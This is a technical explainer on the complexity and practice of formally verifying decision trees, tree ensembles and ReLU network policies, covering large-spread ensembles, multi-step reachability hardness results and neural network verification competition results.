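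If all three trees in an ensemble vote correctly and flipping them takes changes of 1, 2 and 4, flipping the first two is enough to change the outcome. The combined size of those two changes is 2 by the largest change, 3 by the sum of changes and about 2.2 by Euclidean distance. Every vote counts equally, so it is always best to flip the trees that need the smallest changes. The check therefore takes O(nodes + K log K) time for all three measures, even the sum of changes, which makes ordinary stumps hard to check.

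Ordinary training almost never produces large-spread ensembles. In Calzavara and colleagues' experiments, any two trees from an ordinary random forest violated the large-spread condition. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from a forest is also NP-hard. Their training program therefore picks trees with few conflicts and moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a set number of rounds, it discards the tree. For large ensembles, it can also divide the features into groups and train some of the trees on each group, since trees that share no features can't conflict.

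The following results are for ensembles of 101 trees of depth 6, at the largest ε tested for each dataset. "Robust" is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose classification no allowed change alters. Some results are ranges because the verifier for ordinary ensembles ran out of time on some inputs.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
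|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 2 and 6 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| T-shirts and dresses | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Calzavara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable, which is reasonable for the digits but harder to defend for malware, where the error rate rises from 2% to 12%. The large-spread models rely less on some informative numerical features and more on features with widely separated values, which are harder to push across a threshold.

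More trees don't always help either. The large-spread ensemble for web spam with 25 trees of depth 4 is 89% accurate and 85% robust, which is better on both measures than the one with 101 trees. A likely reason is that adding trees leaves less room to keep their thresholds apart.

In return, verification becomes fast and predictable. Checking all the digit test images took 129 seconds for the large-spread ensemble. For the ordinary ensemble, the solver SILVA needed more than six hours with a limit of two minutes per image. With a limit of ten minutes, 166 images were still undecided.

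The restriction suits control policies less well because they have few features, which leaves little room to keep thresholds apart. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.015, at most 34 trees can test it. Four features therefore allow at most 136 pairings of a tree with a feature it tests, so in an ensemble of 101 trees, at least 66 could test no more than one feature each.

A safety rule for a policy may also cover a wide region, but the method allows only intervals of length 2ε. The verifier can split the region into boxes of that size and check each one separately. With ε = 0.015 and four features, a region with sides of 0.15 needs 5⁴ = 625 boxes, and the whole input space needs about 1.3 million. This is feasible with four features but not with hundreds.

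### When trees add scores

Boosted trees output numbers that the ensemble adds up, so some trees matter more than others. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to such ensembles. When the limit is on the largest change to any single input feature, the check takes linear time. The verifier finds the most harmful reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the leaf values.

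Suppose a positive output is correct and three trees output 2, 1 and −0.5. If the lowest values within reach are 0.5, −1 and −0.5, they sum to −1. In a large-spread ensemble, the three leaves with these values always share a common point, so the ensemble can output −1 and the decision can change. In an ordinary ensemble, −1 is only a lower bound, because the leaves may not share a point.

With a limit on the sum of changes or the Euclidean distance, the verifier has to weigh each leaf's effect on the output against the change it requires. This is a knapsack problem, and it remains NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles, because the reduction by Wang and colleagues uses one stump per feature and so produces ensembles that are large-spread for any ε. Calzavara and colleagues solve the problem with a table like the one in Wang and colleagues' verifier, which has a row for each tree and a column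 for each amount of change. The method is exact if the changes can be written as reasonably small whole numbers, and otherwise it can round them in the same cautious way.

They also state that the problem is NP-hard when the limit is on the number of changed features, but their proof doesn't establish this. It represents a number s by a chain of s tests, so a number with 30 digits would require a tree with about 10³⁰ tests. Their own table method solves this case in polynomial time. The table's columns count changed features, and changing features that the ensemble doesn't test has no effect, so the table has polynomial size.

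Large-spread boosted ensembles are simpler to train than large-spread random forests. Boosting builds the trees one after another, so the program can forbid each new tree to use thresholds too close to those of earlier trees. Later trees can also correct some of the errors this restriction causes. With a limit on the largest change, the large-spread ensembles were as accurate as ordinary ones on all three datasets, at 97% for clothing and 99% for digits and web spam. With limits on the sum of changes or the number of changed features, accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. The largest drop was for web spam, from 99% to 96%, which means four times as many errors.

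The verifier was usually much faster. For 500 web spam examples at the largest limit tested, it took 4 seconds, while SILVA took 2,142 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On the digits, SILVA was as fast or faster, and in one case it took 1 second while the verifier took 13. NP-complete problems can be easy in practice, and the large-spread condition is worth its drawbacks only when they are hard.

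### Networks built for checking

A network is easy to check in a region where few neurons can switch between on and off. If only 10 of its 128 neurons can switch there, at most 1,024 linear programs are enough, instead of 2¹²⁸. Training can aim for such networks, but a neuron that never switches in a region behaves like a linear function there, which limits how nonlinear the network's output can be.

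Calzavara and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues with the idea of designing a network's training and verification together. Other researchers have pruned networks or used special types such as binarized networks. According to Calzavara and colleagues, these methods make verification faster in experiments but lack a polynomial-time guarantee like the one for large-spread ensembles. Small weights and few connections aren't enough for such a guarantee, because the reduction from coloured graphs uses networks in which each hidden neuron has only a few non-zero weights, all small enough to write with few digits.

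*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* suggests special architectures, such as input-convex networks, as another way to make verification tractable. In these networks, all the weights after the first layer are non-negative, so the output is a convex function of the input. A single linear program can then find the lowest output in a region, however many layers the network has. The program replaces each neuron's output y = max(0, z) with the two conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Because no later weight is negative, minimising the network's output also brings every y that affects it down to max(0, z).

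Suppose the car accelerates when an input-convex network's output is at most 0. One linear program is then enough to check whether the car ever accelerates in a given region. However, the states in which it accelerates must form a convex set, so if it accelerates in two states, it must also accelerate in every state on the straight line between them. The five-leaf tree violates this condition because it accelerates at (10, 8) and (22, 30) but brakes halfway between them, at (16, 19). An input-convex network therefore can't represent the tree's policy with a single output.

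Finding the largest output of an input-convex network, however, is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. For example, the network that adds up |xᵤ − xᵥ| over the edges of a graph is input-convex. Its largest output for inputs from 0 to 1 is the graph's maximum cut, the largest number of edges that any division of the vertices into two groups can separate, which is NP-hard to compute. A designer must therefore choose in advance which action the verifier should be able to rule out quickly. If the network has one output per action, the verifier can lose even this advantage, because comparing two actions means taking the difference between two convex functions, which need not be convex.

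Input-convex networks also make it easier to bound how much the output can change when the input changes. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. If the output is 5 and the constant is 2, no input change smaller than 2.5 can bring the output down to 0. For a network with d input features, 2d linear programs are enough to compute the constant when the size of an input change is the sum of the absolute changes to each feature. When it is the largest of those changes, 2ᵈ are enough, or 256 for eight features. For Euclidean distance, computing the constant is W[1]-hard in d, even for input-convex networks with one hidden layer.

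## What happens when the policy acts step after step in its environment?

The verification queries so far concern a single decision, but a controller acts repeatedly. Each action changes the state, and the controller then chooses its next action based on the new state. The controller is safe for a given starting region if no run from that region ever reaches an unsafe state.

To follow the car over time, the verifier needs a model of its environment. Suppose each step lasts one second, the vehicle ahead drives at a constant 20 metres per second, and the car gains 2 metres per second when it accelerates and loses 4 when it brakes. In each step,

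x₁ becomes x₁ + 20 − x₂,
x₂ becomes x₂ + 2 or x₂ − 4.

The three-leaf tree brakes if x₁ ≤ 20. Otherwise, it accelerates if x₂ ≤ 30 and brakes if x₂ > 30. A one-step query confirms that the car always brakes when it is within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, but this doesn't prevent a collision. From (22, 30), the car accelerates and reaches (12, 32). It then brakes, but the distance still falls to 0.

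From (22, 25), the car gets as close as 7 metres, drops back to 71 metres, catches up again too fast and collides in step 24. The number of steps a verifier checks is called its horizon, and a verifier with a horizon of 23 would miss this collision.

### Runs as sequences of leaves

Once the verifier fixes which leaf the tree uses at each step, every later state is a linear function of the starting state. Suppose the car first accelerates and then brakes because it is too close. Its distance is x₁ + 20 − x₂ after one step and x₁ − 2x₂ + 38 after two. It collides in the second step if

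x₁ > 20, x₂ ≤ 30, x₁ + 20 − x₂ ≤ 20, x₁ − 2x₂ + 38 ≤ 0.

One linear program finds a solution such as (22, 30). The last two conditions are slanted because the environment mixes distance and speed, even though the tree tests only one feature at a time. Over T steps, a small ordinary tree therefore behaves like a much larger oblique tree, with one leaf for each possible sequence of the original tree's leaves. An original tree with L leaves has up to Lᵀ such sequences.

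A simpler environment shows how quickly the number of sequences can grow. The state consists of a counter i that starts at 1, a total s that starts at 0, and a number b that can start anywhere above 0 and up to 1. In step i, the tree tests whether b is greater than 2⁻ⁱ. If it is, the action subtracts 2⁻ⁱ from b and adds the i-th number of a fixed list to s. Either way, the counter goes up by 1. The tree needs two leaves for each number in the list, and each leaf's action adds a fixed amount to each feature.

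For the list 3, 5, 8, the possible starting states split as follows.

| Steps taken | Number of sets | Range of b in each set | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | above 0, up to 1/2 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | 4 | above 0, up to 1/4 | 0, 3, 5, 8 |
| 3 | 8 | above 0, up to 1/8 | 0, 3, 5, 8, 8, 11, 13, 16 |

The tree has six leaves, so three steps can produce at most 6³ = 216 sets. Only eight arise, because the counter restricts each step to two leaves. Two of the eight are identical and could be merged. But with a list of 50 numbers, the tree has 100 leaves and the runs follow 2⁵⁰ different sequences.

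Deciding whether the total can be 11 after three steps is a subset sum problem. It can, because the tree selects 3, skips 5 and selects 8 when b starts at 0.7. Verifying a single ordinary tree over several steps is therefore NP-hard, even with three features and an environment that only adds the action to the state. Running a tree repeatedly has much the same effect as adding trees together, because both combine many separate choices without listing the combinations.

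The problem is also in NP if the horizon is written in unary, so that a horizon of 50 takes up 50 symbols of input. This follows from an argument in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) for systems that follow a different linear rule in each region. An algorithm can guess the sequence of regions and check it with one system of linear inequalities, whose coefficients gain only a limited number of digits per step. This part of the proof doesn't need continuity, so it also applies to trees, whose actions jump at thresholds, even though the theorem itself is for continuous systems.

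Their hardness proof needs extra work to keep the system continuous. It also encodes subset sum with two features, but the choices are written in base 5 with the digits 1 and 4, and the proof has to control what happens to every number with other digits. The tree above can use ordinary binary digits because it can be discontinuous.

### A tree as a computer program

If the horizon is written in binary instead, 50 digits can represent about 10¹⁵ steps, and a sequence of leaves is too long to write down. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that verifying one tree over such a horizon is PSPACE-complete. The proof uses only single-feature tests and the simplest environment, which adds a fixed vector to the state for each action.

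PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because an algorithm can try all possible solutions one after another in the same memory, and most theorists believe PSPACE is larger. Verification belongs to PSPACE because an algorithm can guess a starting state and simulate the run while storing only the current state and the number of steps taken. The state fits in memory even after a long run, since adding a fixed vector 10¹⁵ times lengthens each number by only about 15 decimal digits.

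To prove hardness, Schilling and colleagues turn a Turing machine into a tree. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step, the head reads the symbol in the current cell. Depending on this symbol and the machine's current mode, the head writes a new symbol and moves one cell left or right, and the machine may change its mode. If the tape is only as long as the input, deciding whether the machine accepts the input is PSPACE-complete.

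The policy's state has one feature for each cell of the tape, one for the mode and one for the position of the head. The tree tests the mode, then the head's position and then the symbol at that position. The resulting leaf contains the action that makes the machine's next move.

In an example by Schilling and colleagues, the machine has three modes (0 for start, 1 for failure and 2 for acceptance) and four symbols (0, 1, and the numbers 2 and 3 as markers for the ends of the tape). If the input is the single symbol 1, the features are

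(2, 1, 3, 0, 1),

which means that the tape contains 2, 1, 3, the mode is 0 and the head is at cell 1, counting from 0. The machine's rule is to replace the 1 with 0, move right and accept. The leaf's action is therefore (0, −1, 0, 2, 1), and adding it gives

(2, 0, 3, 2, 2).

The mode is now 2, so the machine has accepted. If the designer declares every state with mode 2 unsafe, verifying the policy determines whether the machine accepts its input.

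This tree has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 leaves, one for each combination of mode, position and symbol. The proof's general size estimate adds these numbers instead of multiplying them, but the tree has polynomial size either way. For an input with 20 symbols, the tree has 264 leaves, but the machine has about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ possible configurations and may go through a large share of them before it accepts or starts repeating them. The proof sets the horizon to the number of configurations, which takes only 51 binary digits to write.

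The run starts from a single known state, so the verifier never has to split a set of states. It could simulate the run, but this may take too long. In the subset sum example, by contrast, the run is short, and the problem is hard because the starting state is uncertain.

Without a horizon, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the correct answer for every tree. This is true even with only three features, two counters that hold whole numbers and the current line number of a program. The program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop, and such programs can carry out any computation. If line 4 says to jump to line 9 when the first counter is zero, the tree tests whether that counter is at most 0. If it is, the leaf adds 5 to the line number, and otherwise the leaf adds 1. The stop instruction sets the line number to 0, so a verifier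 that could always decide whether the system reaches line 0 would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

The counters in this proof have to grow without limit, but real distances and speeds don't. If every feature stays within a bounded range and the environment only adds fixed vectors of rational numbers, a run can reach only finitely many states from a given start, so the problem becomes decidable. An environment that multiplies features is harder to restrict this way, because a number between 0 and 1 can hold ever more information in its digits. Rounding removes those digits, and Bazille and colleagues show that the problem without a horizon is PSPACE-complete if their systems round every feature down to n binary places after each step, with n written in unary.

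### Networks in a loop

A ReLU network can act as a computer too. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, can simulate any Turing machine. In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer, in a form that applies to verification. Their network maps the current state to the next one, so in a control task it represents both the policy and the environment.

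The network stores the two halves of the tape in two numbers, using the base-4 code with digits 1 and 3 that the narrow network uses in the section on ReLU networks. When the head moves, the network multiplies one number by 4 to bring its next digit to the front. The third number is working space. The fourth is a flag that starts at 0, increases when an invalid digit comes to the front and never decreases.

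The flag prevents numbers that aren't valid codes from producing false counterexamples. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, so its first digit is 0 and the flag rises to ½ in the first step. The forbidden region requires a flag of 0, so this run can never reach it.

The next table compares this result with those for a single tree in an environment that only adds the action to the state.

| Horizon | One ordinary tree | ReLU network |
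|---|---|---|
| One step | linear time for boxes | NP-complete |
| Several steps, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Several steps, in binary | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Unlimited | undecidable | undecidable |

NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which both the evidence and the time to check it can be exponentially long. It contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger. The network's verification problem reaches this class because the network multiplies by 4 at each step, so an exponentially long run can depend on exponentially many digits of the starting state. The run of a tree that only adds fixed vectors can't depend on that many digits.

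The difference in the third row comes from the kind of action each policy can output. A network can output N(x) − x, which gives N(x) when added to x, so it can multiply features even in the simplest environment. A tree can only output vectors from a finite list. If each action could also multiply the features by its own factors, a tree could read and shift the digits itself, and its problem would be NEXP-complete too.

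The worst-case gap between trees and networks therefore largely closes once the policy acts repeatedly. The linear-time guarantee for a single tree applies only to one decision, not to a whole run of them.

### What still helps a tree

Most trees don't simulate computers, and a verifier can use their structure to keep the number of sets small. Schilling and colleagues' algorithm passes the current set of states down the tree. If the whole set lies on one side of a test, the algorithm sends it down that branch. Otherwise, it splits the set and sends each piece down its own branch. It then applies each leaf's action to the piece that reached it, calculates the resulting states in the environment and repeats the process. *VESPA* (2026) uses the same kind of step-by-step analysis with boxes and can check each box against the safety rule in constant time.

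A decision tree helps the verifier because all states that reach the same leaf get the same action. The verifier can cut a set of states into one piece per leaf and analyse the environment on each piece as if there were no controller. With a network that outputs numbers, the action can vary within a piece. If the set is a box and the tree tests one feature at a time, each cut gives two smaller boxes without any approximation. Often a set reaches only one leaf and needs no cut, and neither does a set that reaches several leaves with the same action.

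But the states that the car can reach from a box rarely form a box themselves. Suppose the car is at a distance of 18 to 20 metres and a speed of 24 to 26 metres per second, so it brakes. One step later, its possible states form a parallelogram with an area of 4. The smallest box around it runs from 12 to 16 metres and from 20 to 22 metres per second, with an area of 8. The car can't reach half of the states in this box. If the verifier continues with the box, such errors accumulate and can cause false alarms.

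Schilling and colleagues reduce these errors by representing sets with polynomials and an error interval, but they use boxes when they have to cut a set. In their experience, the number of times a set straddles a decision boundary matters more than the size of the tree. They verified small trees for easier tasks without trouble, but could not verify a controller that has to swing a pole up from a hanging position.

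Networks that output numbers also have an advantage, because they usually respond similarly to similar states, which keeps a set of runs together, while a tree can send neighbouring states in opposite directions. A verifier that doesn't exploit the tree's structure may fail quickly. Schilling and colleagues gave the cart-pole tree, which has only five nodes, to a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. The tool analysed the first four of 25 control periods in 22 seconds but got stuck in the fifth, when it first had to cut a set.

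Proofs for an unlimited horizon are still possible in particular cases, despite undecidability. If every new set lies inside sets the verifier has already explored, further steps can't reach any new states. Schilling and colleagues used this to prove that the cart-pole tree keeps the pole within 0.06 radians of vertical forever. They only had to track the pole's angle and angular velocity, because the tree doesn't use the cart's position or speed. For toy Pong, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* also relied on a set that runs never leave.

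### The quadrotor test

The most direct comparison between a tree and a network concerns a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) following a planned route. Its state has three position and three velocity features, and the policy chooses one of eight actions every 0.2 seconds. The verifier has to check 30 decisions from every starting position within 5 centimetres of the planned one in each of the two horizontal directions.

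*Verisig* (2018) verified a drone's neural policy with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. To limit approximation errors, the researchers divided the starting region into 16 squares and proved for each that the drone stays within 32 centimetres of its plan. Each square took between about 10 and 59 minutes, for a total of roughly seven and a half hours.

Schilling and colleagues trained a tree of depth 10 on 500 of this network's decisions. The tree has 177 nodes, including 89 leaves, so the general limit for 30 steps is 89³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁵⁸ sets. But their verifier handled the whole starting region at once on a laptop and proved that the drone stays in its safety corridor and reaches the goal. The paper's table gives the time as 84 seconds, while its text gives 6.5 minutes and doesn't explain the difference. Verifying the tree was therefore about 320 times faster than the total time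 for the network by the first figure, or about 70 times faster by the second.

Not all of this speed-up comes from the tree. The network's neurons use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, and *Verisig* analyses them with a general-purpose tool that doesn't exploit their special form. The two teams also used different software to calculate the drone's motion, although both programs approximate it with polynomials and an error interval. A finite list of actions is not enough to make verification fast. The network had the same eight discrete actions as the tree, and *Verisig* attributes much of the difficulty to following all the resulting paths, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

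The two proofs also concern different policies. The tree is trained to imitate the network but doesn't reproduce every decision, so a proof that the tree is safe doesn't carry over to the network.

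## How large is the gap when trees and networks are verified in practice?

Verifying the quadrotor's tree was about 70 or 320 times faster than verifying the network it imitates, depending on which of two reported times is right. These ratios depend on the solvers as well as the models, and solvers for neural networks have improved greatly since researchers first compared networks with trees. They now solve most of the queries in an annual competition within minutes, even though the problem is NP-complete.

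### Bounding, splitting and pruning

A modern complete verifier usually starts by searching for a counterexample. It picks an input in the query region and repeatedly changes it slightly to move the output towards the forbidden range. If the search fails, the verifier tries to prove that no counterexample exists.

To do so, it calculates a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's weighted sum z, layer by layer. A neuron whose sum can't be negative in the region is always on, and one whose sum can't be positive is always off. In the small network for the car, at a distance of 10 to 25 metres and a speed of 20 to 35 metres per second, the first neuron's sum lies between −60 and −15, so the neuron is always off and the output can't be positive. This proves that the car always brakes in that region, so there is no need to try any activation patterns.

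A neuron is undecided if its sum can have either sign. The verifier then encloses the output y = max(0, z) between two straight lines. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. Replacing every undecided neuron with one of these lines gives a linear function that is never below the network's output. Finding the largest value of a linear function over a box is easy.

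In the network for the two-clause formula, these lines lower the limit on the output, but not enough to rule out a counterexample. The network adds up |x₁ − ½|, |x₂ − ½| and |x₃ − ½| and subtracts a penalty for each false clause. The query is whether the output can reach 1.5 for inputs between 0 and 1. Each |x − ½| is the sum of two neurons, max(0, ½ − x) and max(0, x − ½). Each neuron can reach ½, so limiting them separately only shows that the output is at most 3. The upper lines, (1 − x)/2 and x/2, always add up to ½, which lowers the limit to 1.5. With these lines in place of the neurons, even the input (½, ½, ½) would reach 1.5, although the network's output there is 0.

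The verifier now picks an undecided neuron and considers the cases "on" and "off" separately. If max(0, x₁ − ½) is on, then x₁ is at least ½, and |x₁ − ½| reaches ½ only at x₁ = 1, so each split in this network amounts to setting a variable to true or false. Suppose the verifier has set X₁ to true, X₂ to false and X₃ to true. The second clause's penalty is still undecided, because its sum x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ranges from −½ to 1. A lower line of slope α for the penalty limits the output to at most 1.5 − α. The verifier can't discard the branch with a slope of 0, but a slope of 1 lowers the limit to 0.5, which is enough to discard it. In the branch where X₁ and X₂ are true and X₃ is false, the verifier finds the counterexample (1, 1, 0).

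This method is known as branch and bound. In principle it always reaches an answer, because splitting every neuron leaves one linear program per activation pattern. In practice it saves time by discarding branches early. In a network with 300 neurons, discarding a branch that fixes only ten of them avoids checking 2²⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. For networks with few inputs, some solvers split the query region into smaller boxes instead of splitting neurons, which also leaves fewer neurons undecided in each box.

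### The 2026 competition

The fullest measurements come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. The previous year's main track had 16 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, and speed did not affect the score as long as a tool met the time limit. The limit averaged about 140 seconds per query in 2026 but varied a lot between benchmarks.

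| Benchmark | Input features | Parameters per network | Queries | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 6 | 275 | 80 | about 30 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 15 minutes |
| Logical formulas | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | 100 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
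| VGG-16 image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

Parameter counts can be misleading. The two-level lattice networks described earlier also appear in the competition and have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero and the networks have only two inputs.

α,β-CROWN won in both years. The α in its name refers to the slopes, which it chooses by gradient ascent. It includes the conditions from earlier splits in the same calculation and does most of this work on a graphics processor. In 2026, it answered 3,164 queries (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. Because it missed only 209 queries overall, it must have answered at least 191 of the 400 in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, whose networks have millions of parameters. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Two developers built it in two months with the AI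 coding assistant Claude Code.

Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for the winner. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network, so the verifier and the running network can disagree about an input very close to a decision boundary. A single decision tree with one feature per test largely avoids this rounding problem because it only compares stored numbers.

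### Why the worst case often fails to appear

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and calculates limits on the output, answered 1,551 queries, or 46%, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Splitting was therefore mainly useful for proofs. This fits the theory, since one input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, while a safety proof may have to cover exponentially many branches.

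The number of undecided neurons matters more than the total number. Many queries allow only small changes to an image, so most neurons may stay on or off throughout the region. One of the competition's benchmarks tests this directly. Its program, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify. For example, a neuron that is always on outputs z, which can also be written as

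c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z).

If c lies inside the range of z, both new neurons are undecided. The hardness of a query therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. Adding redundant tests to a decision tree also slows verification, but only in proportion to the number of nodes added.

Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. For one benchmark, the competition's organisers used image classifiers from certified training, which teaches a network to keep the calculated limits on its outputs tight. They gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries, and it ran out of time on 2,994, or 5%. The results for the CIFAR-10 images follow, where the perturbation is the largest change to each pixel, on a scale of 255 brightness levels.

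| Network and perturbation | Accuracy on unchanged images | Queries that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2 levels | 83.5% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2 levels | 85.4% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8 levels | 57.2% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8 levels | 57.7% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for larger perturbations were easier to verify, even though their query regions were larger. A likely reason is that this training leaves fewer neurons that can switch on or off within a region. But these networks were also much less accurate, so some of the ease of verification came from giving up accuracy.

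The competition even includes networks built from 3-SAT formulas, much like those in the NP-hardness proof, but the formulas are random and have at most 100 variables and 500 clauses. Ordinary SAT solvers handle random formulas of this size easily, so the benchmark is useful for catching errors but is far easier than the worst case.

The 94% figure is not an estimate for all networks that people might want to verify. Benchmarks entered the main track if at least half of the participants voted for them, and their proposers set the time limits. Developers could also tune their tools. Some choices, however, made the queries harder. Kaulen and colleagues explain that, for a vision transformer benchmark, the proposers removed most images that a simple attack or bound calculation could settle.

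### The Pong experiment and what came after

In 2018, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* compared a tree and a network on the video game Pong. The tree learned from a network that plays perfectly. Its training gave more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. The tree reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 without this weighting.

The researchers picked five random states and calculated how much each could change before the policy chose a different action. The 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds per state. The larger tree, with ten times as many nodes, took 36 to 40 seconds, about 13 times as long. For comparison, they trained a separate network on the same seven features and verified it with the solver Reluplex. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

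Verifying the tree was therefore from 4 to more than 1,200 times faster. The result was also more precise, with an error of at most 0.00001 instead of 0.1. But the two policies were different functions, and five states are a small sample.

The experiment didn't use the fastest method for the tree, either. It solved a linear program for each leaf with a different action, although every test in the tree involved a single feature. Chen and colleagues' simpler version of the distance calculation would take only 2,695 subtractions (385 leaves times seven features), which a computer can do in far less than a millisecond.

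Network solvers have improved as well. The ACAS Xu networks, which Reluplex's developers used in 2017, have 300 neurons each. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per query. The Pong times therefore reflect the state of the art in 2018 and are a poor guide to the gap today.

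Fast verification also helps developers repair a policy. In a toy version of Pong with a wall instead of an opponent, the researchers checked a 31-node tree that had played perfectly in 50 test games. The solver found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the error, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. Each verification run took less than five seconds.

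*VESPA* automates this kind of repair. It verifies a tree and traces each failure back to the states where it began. It then continues training, starting half of the practice runs in those states, and verifies the new tree. In CartPole, this increased the average number of steps the verifier could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Without counterexamples, the same loop needed ten rounds to match VESPA's result after two. The earlier work on Pong had proved safety for ten steps in a similar cart-and-pole task, so verifiers for trees have advanced too.

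In 53 of 60 runs on a version of MountainCar, the verifier proved that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps from every standard starting position. (The runs aren't fully independent, because some start from pruned and unpruned versions of the same tree.) The verifier divided the starting positions into 16,384 intervals and represented the possible states with zonotopes, which can have slanted sides. Unlike boxes, zonotopes follow a linear motion exactly, but they are less precise than boxes when the tree's tests cut them.

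High rewards were a poor sign of safety. None of the CartPole trees with nearly the maximum reward passed verification for all 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the verifier encloses the reachable states in larger sets. The verifier also sometimes ran out of memory before finishing, so even a single tree can be hard to verify over many steps.

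### Tree ensembles that imitate networks

In theory, single trees are easier to verify than networks, but ensembles are not. In 2024, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues tested whether ensembles are still easier to verify in practice (*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*). They trained boosted trees and random forests to imitate neural policies, then checked whether either kind of policy could reach an unsafe state.

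Their method comes from *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, where Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann developed it for neural policies. The verifier groups states by a list of yes/no conditions, or predicates. For the car, the conditions x₁ ≤ 20 and x₂ ≤ 30 give four groups. The verifier then determines which groups the policy can reach from each group. The three-leaf tree accelerates when the vehicle ahead is far away and the speed is low. This takes the car from state (22, 30) to (12, 32), so it can move from "far and slow" to "near and fast".

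If no chain of such moves leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. A chain that does may still be impossible, because consecutive moves can rely on different states in the same group. For instance, a car that starts more than 50 metres behind can't be within 20 metres one step later at these speeds. When a chain is impossible, the verifier adds a predicate, such as x₁ ≤ 50, and tries again.

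The verifier uses the policy only to check whether a particular move is possible. The solver Marabou does this for networks, while Jain and colleagues use Veritas for ensembles, which divides a box into smaller ones until it finds one that overlaps only one leaf of each tree. With three or more actions, the solver has to compare all of them together, because accelerating might score higher than braking in one state and higher than coasting in another without scoring higher than both in any state. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) shows that comparing classes two at a time can give incorrect results.

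Veritas accepts only box-shaped regions, but the equations that link one state to the next have slanted boundaries, so Jain and colleagues turn each equation into extra trees. For whole-number features, they add one tree for each combination of values that violates the equation, which gives the action a large penalty when that combination occurs. If x and y range from 0 to 9, the equation y − x = 3 holds for seven pairs and fails for 93, so it takes 93 extra trees. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of features in the equation, but most equations in these tasks involve few features.

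The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck (in two versions) and storing aircraft parts for Airbus in a limited number of racks. In a fifth benchmark, a robot with distance sensors had to avoid obstacles. The ensembles had 5 to 30 trees with depth limits between 4 and 15. Each verification run could use up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

In almost all cases, the ensembles chose nearly the same actions as the networks, reached the goal as often and earned the same rewards. A good ensemble was sometimes hard to learn for the aircraft-parts task, but not for the others. Verification was faster for the ensembles in every case except one, often by orders of magnitude. It timed out after 12 hours for several networks whose corresponding ensembles were proved safe, sometimes within seconds.

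Schubert and Höller verified the same ensembles in 2026 with a different method (*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*). Their program stores all states reached so far in a decision diagram whose branches can merge. At each step, it determines which action the policy chooses in each of these states, applies the actions and adds the resulting states. It stops when it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states.

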